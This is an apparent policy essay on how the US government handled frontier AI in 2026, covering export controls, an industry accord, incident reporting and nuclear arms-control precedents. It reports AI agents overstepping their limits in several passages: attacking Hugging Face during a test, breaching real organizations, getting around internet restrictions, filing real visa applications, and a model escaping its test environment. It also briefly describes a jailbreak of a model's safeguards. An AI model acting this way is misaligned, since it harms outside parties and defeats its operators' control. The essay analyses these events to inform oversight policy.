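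A preview of this kind delays the release of models without slowing their development. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months. If the government takes 30 days to examine each one, customers get every model a month late, but the company still finishes one every four months. A much longer review could eventually slow development, because companies pay for training partly with revenue from sales and partly with money from investors who expect future sales. Thirty days is probably too short to do that.

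### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that it needed a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

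Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters' account of the letter, as relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The order came a day after Warner's testimony, but its immediate cause seems to have been that the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

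Anthropic disputed how much the report showed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as narrow, amounting to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

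Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its own evidence. But if the company's account is even roughly right, Commerce withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users based on one disputed report. That is very little evidence to act on, and officials who doubt that humans could lose control of AI have asked for much stronger proof before they would slow anything down.

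### The legal theory behind the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the department tell a company it needs a license for particular transfers when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence agency in certain countries.

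The department was using both powers in a new way. It treated a model itself as a controlled technology, which the government had never done. The government had tried to control model weights in a January 2025 rule, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that customers' remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

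An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order went beyond what Congress had allowed. Because Lutnick later withdrew the controls, the courts may never decide the question, and the next company to receive such a letter won't know whether it is valid.

Even if the theory is sound, export law is a poor tool for limiting development because it governs who receives a technology. A company that trained a model in Texas with only American staff, and let nobody else use it, would export nothing. The order came closest to slowing research, though by accident, when it stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models they may have helped build. Mayer Brown notes that a broad reading could require licenses for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. Such a requirement could hurt a company that depends on foreign researchers, but Commerce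 removed that obstacle for Mythos 5 within two weeks.

### How the government gave access back

On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to ensure America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

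He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means an item reaching a user who isn't supposed to have it. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier worked in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

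Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. None of the terms limited how capable future models could be.

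The order harmed America's allies more than it harmed Anthropic's research. It cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the leading bodies that assess whether advanced models are dangerous, and some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch". Anthropic finished testing a successor to Mythos before the dispute ended, according to Straight Arrow, although a measure meant to restrain AI development would have applied to that model first.

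### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House's cyber policy office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

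OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary. But the company had good reason to cooperate, because it had just seen a competitor lose its newest product overnight. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI didn't consider the process quite "optimal".

The government delayed the release of OpenAI's models by about two weeks because it was worried about cyberattacks. By July 8 the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company planned to release the models the next day, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

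### Who responded to the summer's break-ins

A few days after that launch, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In these cases, the systems did harm while the developers themselves were running them.

The companies took the strictest measures in response. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused more of its training in September after another agent got around restrictions on its internet use.

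These pauses were development restraint, and they show that a developer can quickly stop part of its work when it thinks it has lost control. But the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume, and a competitor that hadn't had an accident was free to continue.

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry can establish what happened, but it doesn't restrict anyone. The proposals described earlier for the annual defense authorization act, on keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and studying what advanced systems can do, would not limit training either. Bernie Sanders introduced his bill to pause advanced AI development, which is at the severe end of the scale of restraint. But he is a longstanding critic of military spending, so his support for a pause is weak evidence of what security institutions want.

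The Pentagon's digital chief, Cameron Stanley, and research chief, Emil Michael, argued against slowing down. The department's August guidance on AI-written code covered only software that its own programmers use. The June memorandum's orders to adopt frontier models quickly remained in force.

The White House took until September 29 to reach an agreement with the companies, and the agreement left the main work to them.

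### The September accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in an accord to monitor what their models can do. Each company would set up an internal team for this, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent committee to oversee the team. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised it as self-regulation, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

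Administration officials met with the six companies on December 3 to agree on dates. By December 31, each company is supposed to have its team and auditor in place and announce how its internal controls will work. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

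The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This fits the Hugging Face attack much better than the June rules do, since the attack involved no foreign buyer and an export license would not have prevented it. The accord therefore shows that the government had noticed the danger of systems acting on their own.

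But noticing it did not lead to a limit. The accord doesn't require a company to stop training if an auditor finds something alarming. The companies also hire the auditors, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed may be reluctant to recommend an expensive delay. Still, a written warning would at least make it harder for a board to claim ignorance after an accident.

### The Super Intelligence Force

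Five days after the signing, Trump gave Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the job of coordinating AI policy. Clayton had been in office for two months and had earlier run the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump wanted his Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", Trump's term for AI in general.

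Michael is one of three vice chairs, along with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capital executive. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice is an outside participant. The Associated Press reported that the group would also consult consumers, religious organizations and companies that run critical infrastructure.

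Security officials therefore have more influence over AI policy than at the start of the year, but their instructions give them little reason to push for restraint. The Force will treat industry as the main manager of AI risk, according to officials who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Under its charter, it is to review the dangers and the existing ways of reporting incidents, and to suggest how the government could respond better with the powers it already has. Bessent said around the same time that "the people at the labs" must accept responsibility, and he criticized warnings about existential risk as alarmist, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

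The 120-day report from Clayton's Force is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the companies' last deadline under the accord. The Force will therefore have almost no evidence of whether self-regulation works when it reports on what the government should do. The White House can extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to an agency, which would allow time to gather that evidence.

### Reporting what went wrong

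Shortly after Trump announced the Force, Anthropic disclosed another case of a model acting on its own. Testers had asked it to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them.

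The harm was trivial, but the government responded within days. By October 9 the Force had announced that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to repair any damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described this as a more active stance by the administration. In mid-October the Force assigned Michael to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. How binding the disclosure and repair requirements are will depend largely on that process.

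The NSA and two civilian agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including during training. Companies that follow the practices should notice a dangerous system earlier, but they don't need anyone's permission to train it.

Reporting could also address a complaint by officials in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey that the government has to take AI companies' word for what their systems do. Hoefer argues that AI's harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same facts. A few years of reports might show whether models are becoming harder to control as they become more capable. The reports would be more useful for this if people outside the Pentagon could read them, since the official who will design the process has already said he doubts the larger danger.

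On November 5 the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche promised at the same time that American innovators would continue to drive development.

At the December 3 meeting, the White House and the companies also repeated the government's early assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA had previously called such discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a significant threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but not immediate, though the White House chose the more reassuring one for its meeting with the industry.

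### How the measures compare

The table shows where the government's main measures fall on the scale of restraint. Several fall outside it because in those cases the government asks companies to monitor or report on their systems without limiting anything.

| Date | Measure | Place on the scale | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Government preview of new models | Delaying a release | No |
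| June 12 | License for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Restricting access | Yes |
| Late June | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Restricting access and delaying a release | Formally no |
| September 29 | Accord on internal controls and auditors | None | No |
| October 9 | Disclosure of incidents | None | Announced as a duty |
| Mid-October | Practices for handling incidents | None | No |
| November 5 | Justice Department task force | None | Enforces existing law |

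All the restrictions came in June, when officials feared that an enemy would misuse a model. After AI agents attacked organizations on their own, the government asked for monitoring and reports. No measure in the table required a test before training could continue, capped training or halted it. On the evidence of 2026, alarm led to limits on access, but alarm about agents acting on their own, which best supports restraint on development, led to the mildest response.

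Floyd's test for securitization leads to a similar conclusion. Under that test, a threat is securitized when officials change their conduct and justify the change by the threat they named. Lutnick named foreign military intelligence and took an exceptional step to keep models away from it. The government took no comparable step against systems that escape their operators' control.

The difference could have innocent explanations. Commerce had an export law it could use on June 12, while no agency had a well-tested power to stop a training run. The government also had less to do because the companies had paused some training themselves, and people had contained the damage. Officials may also have learned from June that a sudden order can anger allies and shut out useful testers.

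The lack of a suitable law explains some of the gap, but the White House could have asked Congress for one. In June it explicitly disclaimed any power to license development, and in October it put industry in charge of managing the risk. Trump maintains that AI development cannot be held back. An administration that wanted to limit training but lacked the authority would probably have behaved differently.

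### Whether these powers could later serve restraint

Some lawyers and analysts see the same events as the start of stricter oversight. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary preview could lead to more substantial federal oversight of how companies develop models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a related point about what the order sets up, including the NSA's classified tests and a managed review period. Leicht also expects officials who see models early to start using that access to intervene.

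A government needs experience examining frontier models before it can run a sensible limit on training. By the end of 2026, the NSA had the job of testing such models, Anthropic had promised computing power and staff for joint work with the government, and officials were designing a way to learn about accidents. The preview scheme also lets developers ask about models still under development. If a frightening event changed the president's mind about limiting training, these arrangements could save months.

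Industry might resist less than expected. Anthropic objected to the June order but supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. A company that has lost its main product because of an unexplained letter has a selfish reason to prefer a written rule, even a strict one.

The weakness of this reading is that agencies tend to use powers for their original purpose. The NSA is learning to measure how well a model attacks computers, which is little help in judging whether the model would obey an order to stop. Commerce has learned that it can cut off foreign access. An agency could get very good at both and still have no view on whether a company should start a larger training run. Officials who often restrict access might even feel that they had dealt with AI, and become less interested in limiting development.

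The clearest evidence for the more hopeful view would be an agency delaying a model because it had deceived testers or resisted control, with no foreign buyer involved. Extending the NSA's classified test from hacking to those behaviors would also be evidence. The strongest evidence would be a rule requiring a company to show its unfinished model to examiners and wait for their approval before training it further, since that would be the first real condition on development.

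In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a smaller step, requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Automated research is one of the more likely ways for developers to lose control of AI, and a government that knew how far it had progressed could limit it. The proposal comes from outside the government, so it would support the hopeful reading only if Clayton's group adopted it.

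Democrats won majorities in Congress in the November elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate AI companies. Warner's call for mandatory testing could get further in the new Congress, though Trump could veto a bill he thought would slow the industry. If the Force's report recommends only better reporting and faster repairs, supporters of mandatory testing will lack the backing of the president's intelligence chief.

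## How the American security establishment came to accept some nuclear limits

By the end of 2026 the US government had restricted access to frontier models but left companies free to build better ones. That is evidence from only one year under one president, whereas American security institutions have argued about limits on nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Declassified papers show what those institutions were willing to give up and what they wanted in exchange.

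In the first of the four cases below, the government rejected a limit on the hydrogen bomb. In the other three, it later accepted coded locks, a partial ban on nuclear testing and a treaty limiting missile defenses. Only the missile defense treaty kept the armed forces from building something they wanted.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. American officials were soon arguing about whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, with no obvious upper limit.

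The people who wanted restraint were insiders. In 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, asked the scientists on its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out program to build the hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. None of the eight members at its October meeting would endorse a high-priority effort, although they thought one had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

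In 1949, six advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb, because they thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. Two others, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" but wanted to invite other countries to join the pledge. They thought American instruments could probably detect a foreign test even without inspections.

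The advisers also argued on military grounds that the large American stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super about as effectively as an American Super could. In the same report they asked for urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. The armed forces would have received more atomic weapons instead of the Super, though the advisers did not present this as a bargain.

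The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission were divided over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super." Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman their joint memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). They agreed that by 1956 the Super might let the United States destroy little more area in retaliation than additional ordinary atomic bombs would. They also agreed that it might leave the country more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, since a ship could deliver a bomb too large for any aircraft. Lilienthal, Henry Smyth and one other commissioner recommended against building it. Smyth argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to proceed if that failed and the military agreed.

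The heads of the armed services opposed forgoing the hydrogen bomb. On November 23 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defense secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb might deter war and that forgoing it would not stop anyone else from building one. They thought these reasons "decisively" outweighed the moral objections. Strauss took much the same position in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was pressing for a crash program.

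Few of the people involved seem to have changed their minds. Truman complained that the military establishment was "blitzing" him, but he appears to have had little doubt about the outcome, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. In his 1950 *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman said that work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until a satisfactory plan for international control was reached. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. Opponents of the bomb got only the reference to international control, which did not slow the program.

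Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until November 1955, so the Americans could probably have waited and still responded in time. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, because waiting might have been safe for the United States even if it did not persuade Stalin to stop.

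This case is the closest of the four to a proposal to stop developing more capable AI. The advisers were asking the government to forgo a much more powerful system that a rival might build anyway. The Joint Chiefs answered as Jay Clayton and Cameron Stanley answered calls for a slowdown in 2026, and the president agreed with the Joint Chiefs.

### Locks on the weapons, from 1962

By 1960 the United States had deployed nuclear weapons across Europe, and allied crews operated some of the aircraft and missiles that carried them. American custodians were supposed to keep control of the warheads, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy doubted that they always did. Its members asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, which reprints a guide to declassified documents.

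The committee and civilian officials wanted better protection, and engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory were developing a coded lock, now known as a permissive action link. A weapon with this lock will not work until someone enters the right numbers. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy added to the pressure by halting the spread of nuclear weapons to NATO allies.

The Joint Chiefs were reluctant to accept the locks. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough given how quickly troops might have to use them. They had some reason to worry about delay, since a declassified task force report in the National Security Archive warned that an enemy might destroy those weapons before anyone could authorize their use. The task force still wanted the locks to have priority.

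The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order and the advice behind it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes for a lock, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a mentally disturbed individual from setting off a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or in combat.
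4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. He thought protection against seizure needed more research, perhaps on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. He also reported general agreement that the equipment was simple enough that it would not make the weapons less reliable. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which would put locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, in both American and allied hands, at a cost of about $23 million.

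In return, the military got flexibility. Any level of command could hold the codes, and in an emergency officials could release them to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the readiness troops had without the device. The developers changed the device's name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, hoping it would sound less restrictive.

The locks spread unevenly. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows how urgent the program for Europe had become by March of that year. But the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for long-range missiles in the United States until officials had studied whether they were feasible. American missile submarines had no comparable controls until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that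 the Air Force had for years kept a launch code for Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied.

Permissive action links lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use but do not limit how many a country builds. The United States kept adding nuclear weapons in Europe through much of the 1960s, and the locks made that easier for civilian leaders to accept. Better control of AI systems could likewise reassure officials who would otherwise hesitate to depend on them.

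### The test ban, 1963

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere scattered radioactive material far beyond the test sites. An American test in 1954 contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found that children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from tests. Campaigners wanted the testing to stop. Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan also hoped a ban would make it harder for more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

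Early in Kennedy's presidency, the Joint Chiefs wanted more nuclear tests. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to President Kennedy, February 16*, their chairman described an "urgent military requirement" for an accelerated program that included explosions in the atmosphere. He argued that American security depended on superiority in nuclear weapons and that the country should therefore not impose restrictions on itself.

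The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more willing to agree on a test ban, but they could not settle how to check for underground tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. This made the treaty much easier to verify, but it also dropped the restriction that would have limited weapons designers most.

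In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs told the Senate that they could support the treaty if the government adopted four safeguards:

1. An aggressive and continuing program of underground tests.
2. Modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists.
3. The ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly.
4. Better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

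Kennedy accepted the conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. Air Force chief of staff Curtis LeMay told senators that he would probably have opposed it if the government had not already signed it. His answer suggests the president's commitment influenced the chiefs at least as much as the merits of a ban did.

The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty than before it. Fallout decreased greatly, a gain for public health, but weapons development continued underground. Kennedy had won the military's support partly by promising more underground testing, which a full ban would have ended.

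### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

In the 1960s the Joint Chiefs wanted an anti-ballistic missile system, designed to shoot down incoming missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought a large one would be a mistake because he expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles, which would leave Americans poorer and no safer.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an interceptor costs as much as an attacking missile and always destroys one warhead. If each new missile carries three warheads, the attacker can cancel out 300 interceptors by building 100 missiles, at a third of the defender's cost. Real interceptors would sometimes miss, and decoys would fool some of them, so the defender would do even worse.

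A missile defense could also make war more likely. Even if it couldn't stop a full attack, it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first. In a crisis, each government could fear that the other was tempted to strike. By this reasoning, both countries were safer if neither could protect its cities.

This view took years to win acceptance. When President Johnson and McNamara made the argument in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defensive weapons save lives. In the United States, prominent scientists testified that an attacker could overwhelm the planned system, and people near the proposed sites protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. President Nixon's version of the system survived a tied Senate vote in 1969. By the time of the treaty, the Pentagon could not count on Congress to pay for a large defense, and the treaty would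 stop the Soviet Union from building one.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. They later reduced the limit to one site each. Satellites could watch the radars and launchers. An accompanying five-year agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers while the Soviet Union was adding them and the United States was not. In return for supporting the agreements, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted new missile submarines and a new bomber, and the Joint Chiefs wanted assurances about intelligence, modernization and research.

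The same negotiations failed to limit multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The United States had tested MIRVs and was about to deploy them, while the Soviet Union was years behind. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deployment that required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have let them keep testing until they caught up. Neither government pushed hard for a compromise.

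The Pentagon wanted MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads for several targets, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, but it kept them after the 1972 ABM Treaty had limited those defenses. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs later in the decade, and American missile silos became more vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the arms talks for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

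### What made a limit acceptable

The table compares the five decisions, counting MIRVs separately.

| Decision | Could the US check the rival? | What the military got or might have got | President's position | Military value at stake | Was there a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Tests, probably | More atomic bombs | For the weapon | Disputed, possibly huge | No |
| Coded locks | No need | Release of codes in an emergency | For the limit | Some readiness | Yes |
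| Test ban | Yes, for the banned tests | Four safeguards | For the limit | Modest, given underground tests | Yes |
| Missile defense | Yes, by satellite | New submarines and a bomber | For the limit | Doubtful | Yes |
| MIRVs | Poorly | Nothing | Little interest in a limit | High | No |

The comparison between missile defenses and MIRVs is the most useful, because both cases involved the same president, rival and negotiators. Missile defenses were visible from space and might not work, whereas MIRVs worked and satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The hydrogen bomb suggests that being able to detect a rival's weapon and compensate for it is not enough to secure restraint, since the advisers who opposed the bomb addressed both points and still lost to people who thought it might be decisive.

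Frontier AI's perceived military value makes restraint harder to accept. Officials in 2026 described leadership in AI as essential, much as the Joint Chiefs had described the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of restraint would do better to adapt McNamara's argument against missile defense than to claim that AI is useless to armies. He accepted that a defense might shoot down some missiles but expected the rival's response to cancel the benefit. Similarly, if Chinese companies could match each American advance within months, a larger training run might create a lasting danger for only a brief advantage. This argument would not persuade an official who expects automated AI research to make a small lead permanent.

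Compensation would be easier to arrange, but it could defeat the purpose of the limit. If the Joint Chiefs accepted a cap on training compute in exchange for AI versions of the four safeguards, they might ask for intensive work on models below the cap, well-funded laboratories, data centers ready to resume large training runs, and better intelligence about China. Like underground testing, research below the cap could allow much of the progress that the limit was meant to prevent, in this case through better algorithms. Data centers on standby would let either country exceed the cap quickly, which would frighten the other. Better intelligence seems the safest concession, because it would also help to enforce the limit.

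Political leadership was missing in 2026, because President Trump rejected a slowdown, but it is also the condition that can change fastest. Kennedy resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962 and had a treaty against it by August 1963. A later president could move as quickly on AI, particularly after an accident, though Kennedy benefited from years of discussion about a test ban.

The remaining condition is a way to verify that the rival is complying. Satellites can detect large data centers, as they once detected radars, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. The next section discusses this problem.

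### Companies that build for profit

The advisers of 1949 could say that the Super had no known nonmilitary use. The government also owned the bomb material and the laboratories, so the president could stop the program with an order. Companies made money from missiles and missile defenses, but the government was their only customer, so the market disappeared when it stopped buying.

AI companies have many customers besides the government, so they would still have strong reasons to fight a limit in Congress and the courts even if the Joint Chiefs supported it. Concessions to the military, such as a new submarine, would not compensate OpenAI's shareholders. A government might offer the companies guaranteed contracts or protection from competitors, but the nuclear cases don't show how much would be enough.

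The military could also find restraint on AI easier to accept because private companies develop the technology. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs would have been giving up a weapon of their own, whereas a cap on AI training would first restrict companies outside the Pentagon, and institutions often find it easier to support limits on other people's projects. This advantage shrinks as the armed forces come to depend on those companies' models, as they already had by 2026.

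### How far four cases can go

Four cases from one country and one technology can suggest what to look for but cannot establish a rule. The president favored every limit that the military accepted, so these cases cannot show whether compensation would have worked without presidential support. Conditions that fit are also easy to find once the outcomes are known. Whether a weapon's value was "doubtful", for example, may be clearer to historians than it was to the officers who had to decide.

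A different selection of cases could look more or less hopeful. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of working missiles and allow inspectors on each other's territory, which goes well beyond anything in the table. But the Soviet Union also secretly worked on biological weapons, so cases from other countries could look worse.

In these cases, the Joint Chiefs already knew from Hiroshima what nuclear weapons could do, whereas officials considering a limit on AI would have to act on a forecast of what it could do.

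## Whether rival states would accept limits and could check them

American officials who reject a slowdown usually assume that China would keep building. If they are right, a limit on American companies would mostly help Chinese ones catch up. Whether they are right depends on whether Chinese leaders see uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves, and on whether each government could catch the other cheating.

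### What Chinese institutions mean by control

Chinese leaders often call for "controllable" AI, but they use the word to mean different things. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's top leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks. He wanted systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. At the same session he called for AI chips and software that were "independent and controllable", meaning that no foreign government could cut China off from them, and this second goal is a reason to build faster.

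The party also wants to control what the public sees from AI. Chinese rules from 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A model could pass every political test and still resist a shutdown, so censorship isn't evidence that officials have dealt with loss of control. But party rule gives Chinese leaders their own reason to fear loss of control, because the party insists on absolute command of the armed forces and can't command an AI system that nobody controls.

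China's AI Safety Governance Framework deals with human control more directly. The first edition, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, listed the possibility that AI might try to seize control from humans, and the 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Chinese regulators had therefore put the danger in an official document well before Tulsi Gabbard mentioned autonomous machines to the Senate. However, the framework is guidance, not law, and sets no limit on training. It also came from China's internet regulators rather than its military or intelligence services.

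The Ministry of State Security has more in common with the American intelligence agencies, and its public warnings about AI tend to concern leaked secrets and people tampering with AI systems. In August 2025, for instance, it warned that false material in training data could corrupt a model's answers. Like most American officials, the ministry has said much less about what an AI system might do by itself.

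Chinese military authors worry about controllability. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI in 2024 and found repeated doubts about whether the systems were trustworthy enough for war. China's government told the United Nations in a 2021 position paper that weapons should stay under human control.

Such papers are weak evidence of what an army buys or how it fights. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim will be tempted to accept less human control, as an American commander would be. Outsiders know even less about which systems Chinese units have in service, or whether an operator can reliably stop them.

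According to an August 2026 report, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also escaped its test environment. It is unclear whether any Chinese authority responded publicly. If the report is accurate, Chinese officials can't dismiss runaway systems as an American problem, but one report doesn't show that Beijing has changed its mind.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Chinese officials had been fairly dismissive of AI's dangers in 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed in California in 2023 to start talks on those dangers, and a large American delegation went to Switzerland the next year with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said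 Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

The Chinese delegates may have doubted the danger, or they may have believed in it and suspected the Americans of using it as an excuse. That suspicion would have been reasonable, since the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time. More evidence about loss of control would help convince delegates who doubted the danger, but it would do little to ease suspicion of American motives.

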